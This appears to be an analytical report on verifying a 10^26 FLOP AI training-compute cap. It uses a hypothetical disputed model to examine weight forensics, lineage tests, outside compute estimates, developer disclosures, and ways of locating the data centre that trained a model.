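This is a good result, but it doesn't carry over to Model M. The largest set had a thousand images, and the method can only return a size that is among its reference models. To tell 33 trillion tokens from 133 trillion, the analysts would need reference models of similar design trained on both amounts, and training the larger one would break the cap. Smaller sets also produced *larger* add-ons, which Salama and colleagues attribute to faster overfitting. In one experiment, they varied only the number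 of images. If the number of training steps was also fixed, all those models used about the same compute, and the statistic reflected how varied the data was.

In ordinary pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, the most obvious statistics of the weights are poor measures of how long the model has trained. *Diffract* (2026) tracked the overall size of the weights in the matrices and found that it peaked at around 100 billion tokens and then fell, so the same value could come from before the peak or long after it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns a matrix uses. Effective rank is more promising because it fell with training time in nearly all matrices, but it fell by different amounts in different layers, and nobody has used it to estimate the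 number of training tokens.

The most promising measure of how much training a model had received was the damage done by quantization. Quantization rounds each weight to a few bits to save memory, which usually makes the model slightly worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) quantized over 1,500 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The damage grew roughly as the number of training tokens to the power 0.53. The paper's explanation is that heavily trained models rely on fine differences between weights, which rounding destroys. It proposed using the damage to measure how far a model's training had gone.

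For an inspector, the damage from rounding the weights would be a much better measure of training tokens than the loss. Under that law, four times as many tokens would roughly double the damage but change the loss by about one percent. Anyone with the weights can do the rounding.

The earlier study mistook the effect of the learning rate schedule for the effect of more training data. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured the damage from quantization in hundreds of checkpoints from six open projects, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In one model, SmolLM3, the damage rose early on, stayed nearly flat for some ten trillion tokens, and then rose sharply when the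 developers lowered the learning rate.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues confirmed this by training a 160-million-parameter model on amounts of data ranging from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. Once they had lowered the learning rate, all the versions suffered about the same damage. Later steps also changed the amount of damage. Training SmolLM3 on longer passages reduced it, the next stage increased it, and averaging several versions of a model reduced it. An analyst who didn't know the training schedule could easily mistake the effect of a rapid final drop in the learning rate for that of a long run.

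### Whether one model descends from another

Lineage tests, which check whether one model derives from another or both derive from a common ancestor, are much more developed. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest version. A developer could reorder the units inside a layer, along with their weights, without changing what the model does. If two models started from different random weights, similar units would therefore be in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's order. The test pairs the most similar units in the two models and checks whether each pair occupies the same position.

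Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one where the descendant had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. Shuffling a model's units would make this test fail, so they built a second one that lines the units up first. The second test also works between models of different designs, and it traced individual layers of one small Llama model back to the larger model that Meta had cut down to make it.

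Another test, which Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, relies on models remembering recent training data best. If a suspect model predicts the parent's later training examples better than its earlier ones, it probably descends from that parent, because the parent's data was shuffled randomly and an unrelated model's performance should not correlate with the order. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less for all but six. The test does not require access to the suspect's weights, but it does require the parent's training data in order, which few developers publish.

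The main worry is false matches. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) similarly found that some other lineage tests were largely picking up the type of data. Its own test looks for traces of the random starting weights, and was tried on descendants of a Llama 2 model after between five million and 500 billion tokens of further training.

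Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a public tool designed to miss some relationships between models rather than make false accusations. On 15 real models, it found the right parent in all 13 cases and made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons. Zero false matches in 107 comparisons is still compatible with a true false-match rate of nearly three percent.

In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu model from one of Alibaba's, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied it, and people argued for days about what the figure meant. It became informative only when compared with scores for unrelated models, which are usually between 0.3 and 0.7. The dispute looks rather like a small version of the one over Model M, where an accuser should expect to be asked for the same kind of comparison.

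A model's lineage doesn't show how much compute was used to train it, but it can change who has to explain that compute. If Model M descended from a foreign company's model, most of the training may have happened abroad. If State A replied that Model M was only a fine-tuned version of a declared open model, other governments could check that themselves. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) proposes a way to work out from the weights which of two related models is the parent, which would matter if both sides claimed that their model came first. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared over 110 pairs of models and could usually tell models of different sizes in one developer's series from unrelated ones, which might help to identify who trained a model.

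Matching a model to its parent can also set a minimum for its total training compute. Suppose Model M's parent was declared to have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A further 10^25 FLOP of training would bring the combined total to the cap of 10^26, and that is easier to establish than the full 10^26 without a known parent. This only helps if the agreement adds a parent's compute to its descendant's, which the drafters would have to decide. Finding no match proves little, because the parent may never have been released.

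### What breaks the inference

Even a perfect count of pretraining tokens would leave some compute out. Most developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Every attempt uses compute, including failed ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide compute between the two stages in small chess-playing models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share to use on reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the compute budget grew. If Model M's developer had used 32 percent that way, the true total would be about 1.5 times an estimate based on pretraining alone. This underestimate favours State A, at least if the cap counts every stage. *Limite 1B* leaves reinforcement learning out of its total.

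Sparse models cause errors in the other direction. A sparse or mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights on each token, so the N in 6ND should be the number of active parameters, as in *ÜberWeb*. An analyst who used all 500 billion weights when only 50 billion were active would overstate the compute tenfold. Analysts can avoid this mistake because the published files show how many experts the model uses at a time. Correcting the scaling law is harder because the Chinchilla constants describe dense models. Model M is dense, so its analysts don't have this problem.

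Repeated data can make estimates of training compute too low. Training on the same text four times takes four times as much compute as training on it once, but the later passes usually teach the model less. An estimate based on the model's loss will then give fewer tokens than the developer used, and a membership test counts each text only once. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* excluded checkpoints from the second pass through the data because the repetition might have distorted its scaling law. With 133 trillion training tokens, Model M's developer may well have repeated a good deal of data.

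Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is probably the most serious problem for the accuser. The student can acquire abilities that took the teacher's developer far more compute to produce. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) trained students of several sizes on answers from a teacher with 235 billion parameters, some with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning included and some without. On open-ended mathematics, a student with three billion parameters trained with the reasoning scored 55, slightly ahead of one with 14 billion trained without it.

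Distillation still takes compute. The reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times longer than the plain answers, and at equal compute the students trained on plain answers usually did better. In one comparison, two students reached similar scores although one had used five times the training compute of the other. An inspector therefore can't determine a model's training compute from its size and test scores alone. If Model M learned from a stronger model's outputs, analysts who judged it by its performance could conclude that it exceeded the cap when its own training compute was well below it.

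Lineage tests don't help with distillation, because a student starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a student as independent of its teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction". Some researchers are more hopeful. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) tries to pick a student's teacher from a list of candidates, and *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) looks in sparse models for habits that a student has copied from its teacher. Both methods need a suspected teacher to test against. Outsiders would not have one if the teacher was an unreleased model inside the same company, and that model might be the one that broke the cap.

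### How much error the accusation can stand

Suppose that the analysts' uncertainty about Model M is symmetrical in multiples, so that the truth is as likely to be three times their figure as a third of it. In mathematical terms, the logarithm of the compute follows a normal distribution centred on 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A one-sigma factor describes its width. With a factor of 3, there is about a two in three chance that the truth lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. The chance that Model M exceeded the cap is then the area of the curve above 10^26:

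| One-sigma factor | Range holding the truth about two times in three (FLOP) | Chance that Model M exceeded 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 | 98% |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 | 80% |
| 10 | 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^27 | 73% |

The last row shows why governments should be suspicious of such percentages. A method with a factor of 10 can barely distinguish one generation of models from the next, yet it gives the accuser a 73 percent chance of being right. However poor the method, that chance is at least half whenever the central estimate is above the cap. The calculation also ignores how common undeclared runs are, which could change the answer a lot.

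A consistent bias is worse than a wide spread because stating the estimate's uncertainty doesn't reveal it. If Model M's developer got twice as much out of each operation as the developers of the comparison models, through distillation or better methods, the estimate should have been 2 × 10^26. Assuming a standard deviation of a factor of 3, the chance of a breach would then fall from 90 percent to 74 percent. If the developer got four times as much, the chance would fall to 50 percent.

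Nobody has measured the error factor for an estimate based on weights alone. That would take a blind trial on models whose training history the organisers knew, and the well-documented runs that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues followed reached only about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap. The disagreements that Mlodozeniec and Frei found correspond to errors of roughly a factor of 4 to 12 on either side of a middle value, before any error in measuring the loss. A one-sigma factor of 5 therefore looks optimistic. With that factor, the analysts would need a central estimate of about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 14 times the cap, to be 95 percent sure of a breach. Model M's estimate is four times the cap, which would be enough only if the factor were close to 2.

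## How outside compute estimates compare with what developers disclose

Closed models, which developers sell access to without releasing the weights, provide the closest thing to a blind trial of outside compute estimates. Outsiders have published estimates of these models' training compute for years, and developers occasionally disclose something that lets others check those estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that outsiders had typically guessed too high.

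### How outsiders estimate a closed model's compute

The research group Epoch AI keeps a widely used database of training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its staff determine the compute figure for each model. If the developer has published the figure, the staff copy it. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, they count operations, much as in the 6ND rule. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice (typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs).

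For example, OpenAI said that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second and 30 percent utilisation, which gives about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Developers of leading models no longer publish figures like that, so outsiders estimate them. *my picture of the present in ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. It assumes 300 megawatts of power, enough to run about 200,000 H100s, for three months at 40 percent utilisation. The chip's speed is public, but the power, duration and utilisation are all guesses, and an error in any of them changes the estimate in proportion.

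When even the hardware is unclear, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the unknown model's score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple curve relates scores to compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, but an outsider usually doesn't know that ratio.

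Epoch AI labels each entry with a 90 percent confidence interval. If the errors are symmetrical in multiples, as in the earlier calculation for Model M, its labels imply the following for an estimate of 4 × 10^26 FLOP:

| Epoch AI's label | 90% interval | One-sigma factor | Chance that the true figure exceeds 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 2.0 | 98% |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 4.1 | 84% |
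| Speculative | 31 times either way | 8.1 | 75% |

Epoch AI labels an entry "confident" mainly when the developer has reported the relevant details, and a developer hiding a training run will not report them. It gives GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as its example of a speculative entry, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time. The percentages also assume that the estimates are not all wrong in the same direction.

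### What Anthropic disclosed

*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in an article of 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. His co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point on social media and added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

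Anthropic sells small, cheap models as well as large ones, and each counts once, so the largest could exceed 10^26 even if "most" do not. Kaplan included record-setting models, which he did not name, among those below this threshold, so he cannot have meant only the small ones. His statement does not cover models that Anthropic has built but not released.

The figure includes post-training, the stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points to a clarification by McCandlish on this. It is less clear how Anthropic treats computation that supports a run without being part of it. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI listed three examples: training the teacher in distillation, generating synthetic data, and building the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Microsoft used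 about a quarter as much computation on synthetic data for phi-4 as on pretraining it.

These rules can decide whether a developer is in breach. Suppose a training run takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and generating its data takes another 25%. The total is about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer has broken a 10^26 FLOP cap only if the cap counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU's AI Act counts it, while President Biden's executive order did not. Epoch AI leaves it out of its totals.

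Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, points out that the company has campaigned since June 2026 for laws to apply at 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure supports that campaign, though this is no reason to think the statement false. The outside estimates tended to err in one direction, but nobody can work out by how much without a figure for each model.

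Anthropic had made a narrower correction before. Willison (2025) posted a note whose writer had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If an H100 cost two dollars an hour, 30 million dollars would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of 10^26.

### An estimate that was probably four times too high

After the December disclosure, Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, said in a reply to backslashN that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of Opus 4.x, a series of large Claude models. He now thinks several of them were probably below 10^26 FLOP.

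His old figure assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. That is 78 trillion tokens, or 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP by the 6ND rule. He now guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Together, these two modest changes cut his compute estimate to about a quarter of the old figure.

Nesov also changed his mind about the number format, which he had assumed was 8-bit. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts operations in either format equally. An analyst who knew which chips ran and for how long could therefore still be wrong by a factor of two, and an agreement that caps FLOP should specify the format.

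Nesov's case weakens any accusation against State A, because his error appears to be about as large as Model M's margin over the cap. The error would fall well inside Epoch AI's "likely" interval, so his original guess was not careless. If a cap of 10^26 had been in force, a rival government could have cited that guess in good faith to demand an inspection of a company that had nothing to declare.

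An analyst of Model M would at least know the parameter count, but knowing it would have removed only part of Nesov's error. If he had used the correct parameter count and kept his assumption of 120 tokens per parameter, his estimate would still have been 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the cap.

### Why a strong model may still be under the cap

Outsiders who infer a model's compute from its performance are prone to overestimate it, because developers keep finding better data, designs and training methods that reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, assuming that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

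At that rate, a result that needed 4 × 10^26 FLOP would need a sixth as much a year later:

4 × 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the analysts calibrated their curve on models a year older than Model M, and Model M's scores matched those of an older model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. They would accuse State A of using four times the cap when the developer had used two thirds of it. Training methods would improve enough in about nine months to bring those scores within the cap.

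The rate is in dispute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. At that rate, a result that needed 4 × 10^26 would still need 2.1 × 10^26 a year later, and the compute needed would take more than two years to fall below the cap.

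Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in larger runs. So small experiments may well miss much of the gain at the frontier. The sixfold figure could be too high, though, because developers may tune newer models to do well on tests. Even the slower rate would nearly double an estimate based on year-old comparison models, which would make them a bad guide.

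Reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems in steps, can make the comparison unreliable much faster. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77 percent, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Anyone estimating o1's compute from a curve fitted to models without reasoning training would infer a huge pretraining run that never happened.

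Epoch AI recognized this general problem when it estimated the compute of the leading models of 2024 from their scores, and it compared them only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. Analysts of Model M would similarly need to compare it with recent models whose compute they knew. Such models are scarce because the companies with the most efficient methods have the least reason to publish their compute figures.

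### The loss curves

In the two weeks before Kaplan's disclosure, it looked as if developers might settle on a different measure. On 22 November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), he argued that developers should use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposed limits that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

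His data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's private collection. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's curve, but argued against relying on loss alone for a limit, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The figures that 机器之心 took from his charts make the point. The score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

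| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

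The two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because each company tested its models on its own data in its own units. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens. Each token is easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower. Comparisons within one company can also be unreliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI had not corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens.

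A more serious gap for an accuser is that the curves plot loss against time, not compute. If OpenAI or Anthropic had given the compute for each point, analysts could have used recent data to convert loss into FLOP, at least for that company's models. Without those figures, they can't tell how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from bigger runs and how much from better methods. An analyst who applied the pre-2026 relationship to the newest models could mistake a better method for an enormous training run.

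### Measuring the loss of a released model

An outsider could easily measure a loss for Model M by running text through it. Averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens would remove most of the distortion caused by models splitting words differently. The text would have to be new or private, because if the model had trained on it, its loss would be misleadingly low.

The result would not be a point on either company's curve. OpenAI's test code is private, so an outsider would have to use other text. Both companies measured the model after pretraining, but developers often release only the version that has been through reinforcement learning, which changes the probabilities. If State A's developer had not released the earlier version, the analysts would be measuring something related to pretraining loss and would have to guess the difference. With a closed model, they usually couldn't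 measure even that, because most services don't return the probability of every token.

A developer could also worsen its pretraining loss on purpose. 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's examples, which include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and adding other objectives alongside predicting the next token. Such changes need not harm the finished model, and customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. A developer that expected scrutiny could therefore make a large run look smaller with little harm to its business. Making the model do badly on a broad set of capability tests would do much more harm, because the developer would have to damage the product or hide what it can do.

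### Missed models and false accusations

If leading models fit under 10^26 FLOP, a cap at that level may not stop the development it was meant to prevent. Epoch AI had warned of the opposite problem, that regulators with fixed thresholds would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the thresholds. Kaplan thought that, as research became more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even without limiting its own pace.

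backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, called Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, the assumption fails. Nesov was less alarmed. On his guess that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, repeating it would still take about 10^26, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

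Drafters could lower the cap, as Anthropic wants legislators to do with their thresholds. If progress is sixfold a year, cutting the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would offset about 15 months of it, and drafters would then have to cut again. A lower cap would also make undeclared runs easier to hide, because a 10^25 FLOP run needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days.

Progress in training methods lets developers build dangerous models without exceeding a compute cap, and it also makes innocent developers look as if they have exceeded one. The company most likely to be falsely accused is one whose methods are better than its rivals realise, because they will judge its model by the compute their own methods would have needed. That company would also have the most to lose from an inspection, because inspectors would examine the training runs that used those methods.

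Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring developers to confidentially report the compute used at each training stage for their compliant models too. The treaty body could then calibrate outside estimates against recent models, and test an accuser's method on them before anyone requested a challenge inspection.

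## Evidence that ties a model to a particular data centre

Even a perfect estimate of Model M's compute would not show which building to inspect. The weights don't show where the model was trained, because the same training program would produce nearly the same weights in any city. If the developer names a location in the documents it publishes with the model, outsiders can't confirm it from the weights.

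The hardware might in principle leave a trace in a model's weights, since different chips round and add numbers slightly differently. But none of the methods described so far for analysing weights identifies the type of chip or how the developer connected the chips. Such a method would also be of limited help, because developers in many countries use the same few chips and one run can use several types. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites experiments that mixed chip types without making the model worse.

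### From the model to a building

The accuser has to connect Model M to the company that trained it, the company to the computers it owned or rented, and those computers to a site that was running when the model was trained. Without all three connections, inspectors have no good reason to enter one building rather than another.

Model M itself gives limited evidence of which company trained it and when. Lineage tests might link it to the developer's earlier models, and its knowledge of recent events roughly dates some of the training. Training must have ended by the release date, so if the model came out in October, the accuser can concentrate on sites that were running in the year or so before.

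The link between the company and the computers it uses is usually the hardest to establish from public evidence. Outsiders can often find a large data centre and name its owner, but the owner may rent it to somebody else.

### How far the chip calculation narrows the list

The size of the run limits which sites could have hosted it. An H100 can perform just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers (989 trillion). At 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs:

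9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.42 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing Model M's estimated 4 × 10^26 FLOP by that figure gives about 117,000 chips. (Rounding the chip's speed up to 10^15 gives the 116,000 mentioned earlier.) At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw roughly 160 megawatts.

The 1.4 kilowatts includes the chip's share of the server and of site overheads. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives about 1 kilowatt for an H100 in use, including its share of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that, with cooling and other overheads, a large site uses 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment alone, so 1.4 kilowatts is reasonable, if slightly high.

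Most countries have few data centres that draw 160 megawatts. Suppose State A has eight. If two opened after Model M's release and three others belong to rival developers that don't rent out their machines, three candidates remain.

However, a site's power is an unreliable guide to its compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips together are as fast as 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents. The Huawei site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and the Google site about 1.2. At the utilisation assumed above, training Model M would take about 144 days at the Huawei site and 59 at the Google site. An accuser who looked only for sites with at least 160 megawatts would treat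 the two as much the same.

The list of candidates grows quickly if the developer trained differently. Using 8-bit numbers halves the number of H100s needed, and a longer run reduces it further. Parshall also finds that Nvidia's most efficient newer servers need about half the power per H100-equivalent. Keeping the 1.4 kilowatts for H100s gives:

| How the developer trained Model M | H100s or equivalent | Power |
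|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 100 days | 117,000 | 160 MW |
| 8-bit, 100 days | 58,500 | 82 MW |
| 8-bit, 200 days | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 8-bit, 740 days | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 8-bit, 740 days, newer chips | 7,900 | 5.5 MW |

The 740-day run is an extreme case. Developers avoid very long runs because a rival that starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake them. Rahman calculates the longest worthwhile run by adding the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, training efficiency and spending, and dividing one by the total. At current rates, the limit is about four and a half months. A strict agreement that slowed all three would raise it to about two years, making small, slow runs more attractive.

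Model M could quite plausibly have been trained in 8-bit precision over a few months, so the accuser should consider sites well below 160 megawatts. State A might have eight sites at that size and thirty above 40 megawatts.

### Satellite and thermal images

Satellite images are the best-tested way to find and measure large data centres. Analysts look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation next to a big building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, then uses that estimate to work out how much computing equipment the site could support.

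Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 160 megawatts, that means between 114 and 224 megawatts. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other figures, they were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. However, it had partly tuned the method on those same cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. Its staff once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment visible from above.

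Finding the data centre is a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The paper notes that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis, and that the owners had not tried to hide the buildings. It argues that a determined state might conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though with difficulty. Unusual hiding places are probably not the main worry. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could train a model on that scale only under demanding conditions, because the machines need so much maintenance, and that it is easier to disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building.

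Satellite images are also better evidence of construction than of use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a finished building changes little from month to month, and that cars outside show only that staff are probably there. Thermal images might show whether the building was giving off heat. SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres in March 2026, but the Federation of American Scientists lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research. Even if heat were detected, it would not show whether the data centre was training a model or running a chatbot for customers.

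### Power records

Electricity records can show when a site was running, and utilities already use them to find hidden loads. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, in British Columbia, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded. The utility cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 percent, although each site used only an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts, thousands of times less than a 160-megawatt load.

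However, BC Hydro was searching its own network, while State A's records belong to State A or its utilities. A foreign accuser would need access under the agreement or would have to steal the data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists espionage as one way to get it. Even genuine records could be misread, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten note that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

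A fast enough power meter could distinguish training from other AI work. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked that rhythm in simulated power data and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a one percent false-alarm rate. A developer could disguise training by varying the work in each cycle, but in small experiments this required roughly twice to nearly four times the compute to train an equally good model.

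This method would be useful at declared sites, but it probably comes too late for Model M because the meter has to take at least two readings a second during the run, and utilities normally store readings every 15 minutes or every hour. Kimpson and colleagues have also not tested the method on a real large data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger false detections.

### Chip sales, cloud contracts and company statements

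Sales records are much better at identifying who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78 percent of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to an owner, but only 15 percent to a building. Epoch AI has since found many more sites. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its data centre list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. An accuser using the list could therefore easily miss the right building.

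*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. If an agreement required such tracking, the resulting records could supply much of the evidence against State A. Sales records alone are weaker evidence, because a buyer can resell chips or use a shell company, and a cloud provider that buys 100,000 chips may never train a model itself.

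A cloud contract would be the best evidence linking a developer to its computers, since it normally names the customer, the capacity and the dates. Contracts are usually secret, and outsiders learn of them mainly through announcements and leaks. A developer can also split a training run among several providers so that no single contract looks large enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to keep each below the amount that a bank must report.

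Companies announce a lot about their data centres, but they have reasons to exaggerate. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. An accuser who relied on Khazna's original schedule would have expected the site to be running by September 2025, over a year before the date the company later gave for finishing even the first phase.

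Claims about which chips trained a model need similar care. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, asks whether that is technically plausible. A company might want to advertise its independence from Nvidia or conceal chips it should not have. If Model M's developer made a similar claim, the accuser could use it as a lead but shouldn't use it to rule out other sites.

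### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A witness could connect Model M to a building directly. The best testimony would come from someone who knew both the model and the building, or from two people whose accounts fitted together. An engineer who launched the run would know the model and perhaps the cluster's internal name, but might have worked in another city. A technician would know the building but might not know which model the machines were training.

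A large run needs many staff. Rahman cites Meta's record of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training a Llama model. At that rate, 117,000 H100s running for 100 days would have about 5,600 failures, or 56 a day. A developer could easily keep the model's name from the repair crews, but they would know that thousands of chips were working on one job.

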